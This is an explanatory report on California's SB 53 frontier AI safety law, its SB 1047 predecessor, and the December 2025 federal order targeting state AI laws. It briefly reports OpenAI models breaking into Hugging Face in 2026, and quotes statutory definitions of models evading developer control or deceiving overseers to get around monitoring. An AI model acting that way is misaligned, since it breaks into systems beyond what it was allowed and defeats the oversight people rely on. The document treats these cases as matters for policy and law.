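# California's SB 53 and the December 2025 federal order against state AI laws

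## What SB 53 and the December 2025 order are

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes it as the nation's first frontier AI safety legislation. The act mainly requires disclosure. Companies that build these models must publish certain facts about each one they release and report serious safety incidents to the state. The largest must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Employees who assess such risks get legal protection if they report a danger. A legislative analysis,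 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), compares the bill with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed. The committee considered SB 53 narrower and noted that it sets no particular standards for the companies' plans.

The December order is President Donald Trump's instruction to the federal government on state AI laws, signed on December 11, 2025, about ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. In the official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump objects to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and calls for a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until Congress passes one, federal agencies are to act against the state laws that the administration finds most onerous by suing states, withholding some of their broadband money, and preparing federal rules and policies that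 might displace state ones. White House advisers are also to draft a bill for Congress. Trump criticizes a Colorado law by name in the order but does not mention SB 53, although a leaked draft included criticism of both.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds the judges of every state to it. Under the doctrine of preemption, which rests on this clause, a valid federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, sorts the Supreme Court's preemption cases into several kinds.

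In express preemption, Congress overrides state law explicitly in the text of a statute. Federal air pollution law, for example, forbids states to adopt their own emission standards for new motor vehicles.

Courts infer field preemption without such wording where federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. A state rule is then invalid even if it agrees with the federal ones. In 1941 the Supreme Court struck down Pennsylvania's registration scheme for foreigners on this basis, because Congress had already set up a complete scheme of its own.

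Conflict preemption is narrower. It blocks a state law only when that law conflicts with a federal one, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. In 2012 the Court struck down an Arizona ban on unauthorized immigrants seeking work because the ban conflicted with federal immigration law.

In every kind of preemption case, judges ask what Congress intended. They sometimes start by presuming that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional power to protect health and safety. That presumption would help a safety law such as SB 53, but it is unreliable. The Congressional Research Service lists half a dozen cases between 2000 and 2013 in which the Supreme Court found a state law preempted without mentioning the presumption.

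Congress can also limit preemption with a savings clause, which protects chosen categories of state law. A federal statute may set a floor, which allows stricter state laws, or a ceiling, which overrides them. Much of the argument in Congress about state AI laws is over that choice. Supporters of preemption argue that companies selling across the country need one set of rules, ideally written by people with national expertise. Opponents answer that states should be able to experiment, and that voters can hold a state legislature to account more easily than a distant federal agency.

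SB 53 includes a clause saying that the act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law," according to the full text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This clause changes little, because the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect without it. A neighboring severability clause is of more practical use to California. If a court strikes down one duty, the others survive wherever they can work without it.

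### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

An executive order is a directive from the president to the officials who work under the president. It can set a policy and tell agencies to pursue it with their existing powers, but it is not a statute and cannot direct state legislatures. As Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Congress can preempt state AI laws by legislating, but the president generally cannot do so alone, and the December order does not purport to. Its signing on December 11, 2025 did not change the duties that developers were preparing to meet under SB 53.

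Officials must carry out Trump's order "consistent with applicable law," and the Commerce Department is to withhold broadband money only as far as federal law allows. If an agency has no statutory power over AI companies' safety disclosures, the order does not give it any.

The order can displace SB 53 only if a court, a federal agency or Congress acts. A judge could accept the Justice Department's argument that existing federal regulations preempt the act, or that it violates the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits state laws which discriminate against or unduly burden trade between states. A federal agency could adopt a regulation that preempts the act, if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. Congress could also pass a law that preempts the act. Withholding federal money would leave the state law in force, but the state would have to decide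 whether keeping it is worth losing the money.

Lawyers who advise companies read the order in much the same way. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a law firm's client alert, says that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, goes further and has disputed the administration's authority at every step since. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a trade news report, sums up the year that followed: the main attempts to override state AI laws came from an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

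### What a frontier model is

SB 53 applies to the developers of "frontier models," which are foundation models trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations," or steps of arithmetic. Foundation models are the general-purpose kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines them as models that are trained on broad data, produce general output and can be adapted to many tasks.

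An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Integer operations work on whole numbers, and floating-point operations work on numbers that can have a fractional part. A model consists largely of an enormous collection of numbers called weights. During training, computers run data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. Each round requires many operations, and 10^26, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, is the total across all rounds, not a number per second.

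Engineers often estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Developers cut training text into word fragments called tokens. Training a model with one trillion weights, all used on every token, on 17 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or 1.02 × 10^26, which is just over California's threshold. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, would take almost 3,200 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand of them would take a little under four months, and longer in practice, since chips seldom run at their rated speed.

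Developers must also count the computing they use to change a model after the original training run, such as for fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train is below the threshold. If its developer then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and SB 53 applies.

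The amount of computing used to train a model is only a proxy for what the model can do. Developers can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But a more efficient training method may produce an equally capable model with less computing, and a fixed threshold would then miss it. The legislature anticipated this and required California's Department of Technology to assess, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether the definition still captures frontier models and to recommend changes if it does not. The act also sets a revenue threshold, and its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers," those with annual revenue above $500 million.

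### The people and agencies involved

Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 as a Democratic state senator. Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the first bill, convened experts to advise on a replacement, and signed the second. His signing statement presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Only the office of Attorney General Rob Bonta can sue companies for the act's penalties. Bonta wants to go further than SB 53. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that he and a state senator have made a new proposal to slow the development of AI. The Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives reports of safety incidents. Large developers also send it confidential summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of their models.

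The December order gave the Justice Department 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026. Commerce was then to make states with laws on that list ineligible for part of the money in the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion federal grant program for internet access.

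The order also calls for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees broadcasting, telephone and similar services, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This part of the order is the closest to SB 53's subject, since SB 53 is largely a reporting and disclosure law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. The administration has said that Colorado's law does this.

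### Where the law stands, and a timeline

As of early December 2026, SB 53 is in force. Congress has not passed a law overriding it, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats it as a law that California is putting into practice. The federal government does not appear to have sued over it. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year mentions only one Justice Department suit, which concerns Colorado's law, and a federal case against California's would have been major news.

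- February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- January 7, 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).
- June 2025: Newsom's expert group publishes its final report, whose recommendations SB 53 seeks to carry out.
- July 2025: The US Senate almost unanimously rejects a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) recounts.
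- September 13, 2025: The California Senate gives SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, by the tally in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- November 20, 2025: A draft of the December order leaks, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).
- December 10, 2025: The US House passes a defense bill without a ban on state AI laws, the second time that year that Congress has declined to preempt them, The Spokesman-Review reports.
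- December 11, 2025: Trump signs the December order.
- January 1, 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- January 9, 2026: The Justice Department sets up the AI Litigation Task Force.
- March 11, 2026: The deadline for the Commerce list and the FTC's policy statement arrives.
- March 20, 2026: The White House publishes its recommendations for a federal AI law.
- May 14, 2026: Colorado replaces its AI law before any court has ruled on suits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.
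- June 2026: Two House members, one from each party, release a draft that would bar state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
- July 1, 2026: The FTC votes 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement, more than three months after the deadline.
- July 2026: Members of Congress propose federal power to shut down dangerous AI systems after OpenAI models break into the AI startup Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.
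- October 2026: AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, compares the frontier AI laws of three states: California, New York and Illinois.
- November 19, 2026: Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposes that the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, leave more protective state laws standing.
- December 7, 2026: California lawmakers introduce bills that include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

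## The veto of SB 1047 and the fight over SB 53

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take specific precautions, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish the precautions they have chosen. Much of that difference resulted from opposition to SB 1047 in 2024, and some from a second round of lobbying in the summer of 2025.

### What SB 1047 would have required

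SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's requirements in its September 2025 analysis of SB 53. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against cyberattack, ensure that the whole system could be shut down, and take reasonable measures against "critical harm," such as mass deaths or crippled public infrastructure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm or help someone else cause it, keep the results, and put safeguards in place. The bill would have prohibited the release if the risk was still unreasonable. Outside auditors would also have checked each company's safety practices once a year, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

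Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have had duties, chiefly to find out whether a customer planned to train a model of this size. A Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model as the technology changed.

The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, those caps would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages or an order to stop the violation.

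Wiener softened the bill in August 2024, before its final votes. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* describes the changes, several of which came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The amendments moved the Board into an existing state agency. They allowed the attorney general to sue only after a model had done harm or when it posed an imminent threat to public safety. Developers who wrongly certified a model as safe would no longer risk perjury charges, and a company that spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model would not be liable for it.

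### The case against SB 1047

These changes did not satisfy most opponents. In a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, opponents acknowledged the amendments but still asked for a veto. They argued that the bill should have regulated the misuse of models rather than their development. Regulating misuse is reasonable for fraud, where there is a person to punish, but it works poorly when a model escapes its developer's control, because then nobody has misused it.

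On August 15, 2024, eight Democratic members of the US House from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, which they admitted was unusual for members of Congress. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), Zoe Lofgren led the group, with Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy," so the bill relied on standards that experts were still developing. They thought it focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected visible harms such as misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). They also expected it to put California's economy at risk for very little gain in safety.

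The point about deepfakes was the weakest of these, since the legislature addressed those harms in separate bills. Newsom signed 17 other AI laws that session, some of them on deepfakes and the labeling of AI output. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, answered the eight members in an open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi found it surprising that members of a gridlocked Congress would obstruct a state that was making progress. This was a fair reply to politicians who preferred federal rules, but it did not address the complaint about immature methods.

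Opponents had a more concrete case on open models, whose weights developers such as Meta publish so that anyone can download and alter them. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that a developer could run every proper safety test and still be liable if a stranger modified the model and caused harm with it. The $10 million amendment protected small companies that modified a model, but it did not help the original developer, whose liability was Surman's concern.

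OpenAI (2024) made the fullest argument for leaving the subject to Washington, in a letter to Wiener on August 21, 2024. The company argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters, and that federal agencies have the expertise and intelligence to handle them. It said that if states competed with those agencies for the few available experts, both would be weaker. OpenAI also warned that engineers and companies would leave California. Wiener replied that Congress was not going to act. Apart from banning TikTok, he said, it had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks." Wiener's prediction has held up. OpenAI had cited President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence that federal policy was taking shape, but the federal government has since rescinded that order, and Congress has not replaced it with a comprehensive law.

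AI researchers publicly disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's models, supported it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, opposed it.

### Newsom's veto

SB 1047 passed both houses easily, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the view that California had no role, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

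Newsom objected to the bill's design. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He said it also ignored how models were used, so a large model doing something basic would face the same strict standards as one that made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis," meaning evidence about what AI systems can do and where their abilities are heading.

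The first two objections are in tension, since one is that the bill is too narrow and the other that it is too broad, as a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office remarked. SB 53 does not really resolve either objection. It has the same computing threshold, applies regardless of what customers do with the model, and exempts more companies from its main duties than SB 1047 did. SB 53 dropped the ban on unsafe releases, the compulsory shutdown capability, the audits and the liability for harm, much of which industry had fought hard against. The strictness of SB 1047 probably counted for more in its defeat than the veto message suggests, and Newsom opened that message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

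Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, publicly thanked Newsom. In a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that AI rules belong at the federal level. Wiener called the veto a setback that left powerful companies with only voluntary, unenforceable commitments. Since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, he has said that SB 1047's critics were wrong, but Lofgren and Khanna have told Mission Local that they do not regret opposing the bill.

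### "Trust but verify"

Newsom asked three academic leaders for the evidence he thought was missing. They were Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Because Li had opposed SB 1047, it was hard to dismiss the group as supporters of that bill.

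The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, so the state should require them to disclose what they know, and outsiders should be able to check those disclosures.

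To show why checking was needed, the group cited tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research on smoking, and oil companies, which did not fully share what their own scientists had found about climate change. Bommasani and colleagues were careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives, but they found the industry secretive. An index of 14 major developers for 2024 gave them average openness scores of 47 percent for their models' risks, 31 percent for their efforts to reduce those risks, and 15 percent for their models' effects in the world.

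Three of the group's recommendations shaped SB 53:

- **Outside assessment.** Developers mostly test their own models or pay contractors to do it. The group considered independent evaluators essential, partly because they have no commercial tie to the developer. It also asked for legal protection for these researchers, since many companies' terms of use let them ban people who probe a model for flaws.
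- **Whistleblowers.** Many existing laws protect only employees who report illegal acts. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law, so the group suggested covering a wider range of reports.
- **Incident reports.** The group wanted compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. The state should begin with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because a flood of trivial reports would hide the important ones.

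On the dispute over hypothetical risks, the report argued that policymakers can act on good predictions as well as on past harm, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. The evidence had also grown since the veto. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But the report also described current methods of testing models as "nascent and ad hoc," which is close to what the eight House members had written. Together, these two findings make a fair case for starting with disclosure, because a state can require companies to say which tests they run even if it doesn't yet know what a good safety test looks like. However, Bommasani and colleagues warned that disclosure often needs some means of verification before it makes anyone accountable.

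### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

In the spring of 2025, before the final report appeared, SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. Both provisions came from SB 1047. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0 on May 28, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025).

On July 8, three weeks after the report appeared, Wiener added the main safety provisions to SB 53. Large developers would have to publish a safety protocol, publish a report on each new model, and tell the attorney general about critical safety incidents within 15 days. He left out the most disputed part of SB 1047, which was companies' liability for what their models did. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes his social media announcement, which ended with the words "No liability." Companies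 could still face a penalty for failing to publish or report.

A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stricter. Its most important amendment required an outside auditor to check every year, starting in 2030, whether a company was following its own safety protocol. The delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The committee also required companies to alert law enforcement within 24 hours to an incident that posed an imminent threat, and to disclose whether they could shut a model down. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require them to be able to. To spare startups, the committee exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue.

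The audit duty lasted about seven weeks. Amendments dated September 5 removed it, along with much else:

- The revenue threshold for the heaviest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. This left out red-teamers, the specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses, when they work for an outside firm.
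- Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. They would send the state confidential summaries instead.
- The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Department of Technology would only advise the legislature on it.
- Several kinds of incident became reportable only if someone was hurt. In July a developer had to report any theft of a model's weights, and in September only a theft that led to death or injury.

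Some changes since July made the bill stricter for companies. The threshold for catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Developers with little revenue, which the July amendments had exempted entirely, now had to publish basic facts about their frontier models and report incidents.

San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organization, attributed the September changes to intense lobbying by AI companies. The official record partly supports this, since the Assembly committee wrote that the amendments addressed opponents' concerns. In a later story, San Francisco Public Press reported that Wiener could not recall key details of the last-minute changes to the whistleblower provisions when a reporter asked him in November. The same story also lists the companies' right to redact trade secrets among the concessions in the final law, but the July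 8 version already included that right.

### The case against SB 53

In a letter to Newsom on August 11, 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat AI developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), was written by Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. He argued that similar duties in several places waste effort, and that only national bodies can run tests that need secret information. He also warned against a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation," a reference to a state law that many builders blame for delaying construction.

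Lehane had a point about testing, since California has no agency equipped to do it. But SB 53 does not require the state to test anything, and his proposal would have let developers sign another document instead of meeting a duty that the attorney general could enforce. The final bill adopts a small part of his idea by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules, if the federal standard is at least as strict. OpenAI has since moved far from Lehane's position, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

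The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. The three trade associations argued that a law about catastrophic risk should be based on how risky a model is, not on how much its developer earns. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had shown that a small firm could build a very capable model. Newsom's own experts, Bommasani and colleagues, had also cautioned against thresholds based on the size of the developer. The Assembly committee answered that small frontier developers keep some duties and that the state will review the definitions every year. This only partly answers the objection, since a small company with a dangerous model does not have to publish a plan for managing the danger. But the associations' remedy would have extended the law to startups, which OpenAI had asked the state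 in a letter to exempt.

The associations also objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. But the amount depends on how serious the violation is, and the maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as a large frontier developer. On whistleblowers, the associations thought that existing law was sufficient and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a test. But the working group had already pointed out that much dangerous conduct is legal under existing law.

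Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some California AI bills might violate the dormant commerce clause. The firm and Meta also pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, according to New York Times reporting cited in *California’s newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted*. Because the money was for supporting politicians rather than defeating one bill, it is better evidence of the industry's political influence than of what changed SB 53. In the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, Wiener responded to those who preferred federal rules by saying he had no faith in Washington to pass meaningful ones. He described the Trump administration's efforts to block state AI laws as the president "rewarding his funders."

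### Supporters, and critics who wanted more

Anthropic was the one major frontier developer to endorse the bill before it passed. In a letter that the Assembly committee reprinted, the company said that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. It praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure rather than the technical mandates in SB 1047. Its main argument was that, although Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already published safety frameworks voluntarily, growing competition would tempt each of them to do less, and a legal duty would remove the advantage of cutting back. Anthropic had an interest in the law, which would burden it little and bind its rivals. But its rivals were publishing such frameworks too, so the dispute was over whether the state should be able to enforce them.

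The bill's official sponsors were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Labor unions, children's advocates and AI safety organizations also supported it.

Some who favored regulation thought the legislature had given away too much. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, calls the bill a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. The most specific criticism concerns the lost audits. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that without them, enforcement relies more on trust than on verification. If a company quietly ignores its own safety plan, the state will probably find out only if an employee speaks up. This is a serious gap by the working group's own standard, because independent checking was half of its formula. Transformer also gives the best reply, which is that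 people who sue a company over a later harm can use its published safety policies to show a court what reasonable care looks like. SB 53 may therefore make existing liability easier to prove, though it creates none itself.

### The final votes

The Assembly passed SB 53 on September 12, 2025 by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8, according to the official history on LegiScan. The legislature's floor analysis lists the Assembly vote as 45 to 7, but it was written before the roll call was available. The roll call on FastDemocracy (2025), a site that tracks legislation, lists 14 members as not voting, which together with the 59 and 7 accounts for all 80 Assembly seats. Only three senators had missed the unanimous vote in May, so at least five of the eight who voted no in September had supported the earlier version.

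Newsom signed the bill a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The two compare as follows.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Developers of any covered model | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety testing | Compulsory before release | Companies describe and follow their own approach |
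| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown capability | Compulsory | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None; companies disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then up to 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Liability for harm | Yes | None under the act |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who report violations | Employees who work on safety risks |
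| State oversight | Board of Frontier Models, attorney general | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general |
| Computing clusters | Operators must screen customers | No duties |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned |

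## What SB 53 requires

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is 16 pages long and adds provisions to three of the state's codes. Sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code contain most of the requirements for developers. Sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code protect whistleblowers, and section 11546.8 of the Government Code concerns CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. Section 5 of the act, which is not part of any code, contains most of the clauses on federal law.

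### Which models and companies are covered

Section 22757.11(i) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification. The legislature did not mention computing used for failed experiments or for generating synthetic training data, so a developer can probably leave it out of the total.

Section 22757.11(h) defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and that "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power. Because intention counts, a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run, months before it has a finished model. Only the company's own computing seems to count. If so, a startup that downloads another company's frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power would have no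 duties under the act.

Section 22757.11(j) defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. For a small laboratory inside a large technology group, the whole group's revenue therefore counts toward the threshold. A company that first passes $500 million in 2026 takes on the heavier duties in 2027.

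Few companies met these definitions at first. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one.

### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

Most of the act's duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk." Section 22757.11(c) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. It must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

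- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Section 22757.16 adds that a fall in share value is not property damage, so a stock market crash would not qualify by itself.

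These conditions exclude some very serious events. LawAI points out that a cyberattack, however large, falls outside the definition if a person directs the model to carry it out. Hundreds of deaths that a model contributed to might also fall outside it if they happened at different times and in different ways, because they might not count as a single incident.

A "critical safety incident" is an event that a developer must report. Section 22757.11(d) lists four kinds:

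- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

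Only deception is reportable before anyone is harmed. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's definition of a reportable incident also failed to cover the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, and that Wiener considers this gap a mistake.

### The frontier AI framework

Section 22757.12(a) requires each large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

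1. incorporating national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. setting thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
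5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new public report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from tampering or theft, by insiders as well as outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that all this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

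The company chooses its own approach to each item. For example, it sets its own danger thresholds, and it could probably satisfy the fifth item by explaining that it seldom uses outside testers. But it must then comply with its own framework. If a large frontier developer promises in its framework to test whether each model could help someone build biological weapons, and then breaks that promise, the attorney general can sue. Before SB 53, a company could quietly drop such a test.

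This gives companies a reason to promise little, because a framework that names particular tests and pass marks is easier to violate than one that commits the company to "appropriate" testing. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others predicts that choices such as how detailed to make the frameworks will shape the law for years.

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, section 22757.12(b) requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, even if it weakens the company's own rules.

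### The transparency report

Section 22757.12(c) requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report must include the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

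For each new model, large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their framework. They can include these summaries in the system card or model card that many companies already publish to describe a new model.

"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore give a model to outside testers, or use it internally for a year, without publishing a transparency report.

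### Reports to the state

Under section 22757.12(d), a large frontier developer must also send OES a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models. The summaries are due every three months unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule and informs OES in writing. OES must limit staff access to those with a specific need to see the summaries.

Under section 22757.13(c), every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours. Both periods start at discovery, so a company that doesn't notice an incident for six months still has 15 days to report it after discovering it.

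The incident report is short and gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident was connected with internal use. Members of the public can also file reports, but OES has to review only those from developers. According to the California Department of Technology's web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, companies send their incident reports and internal-use summaries to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of OES.

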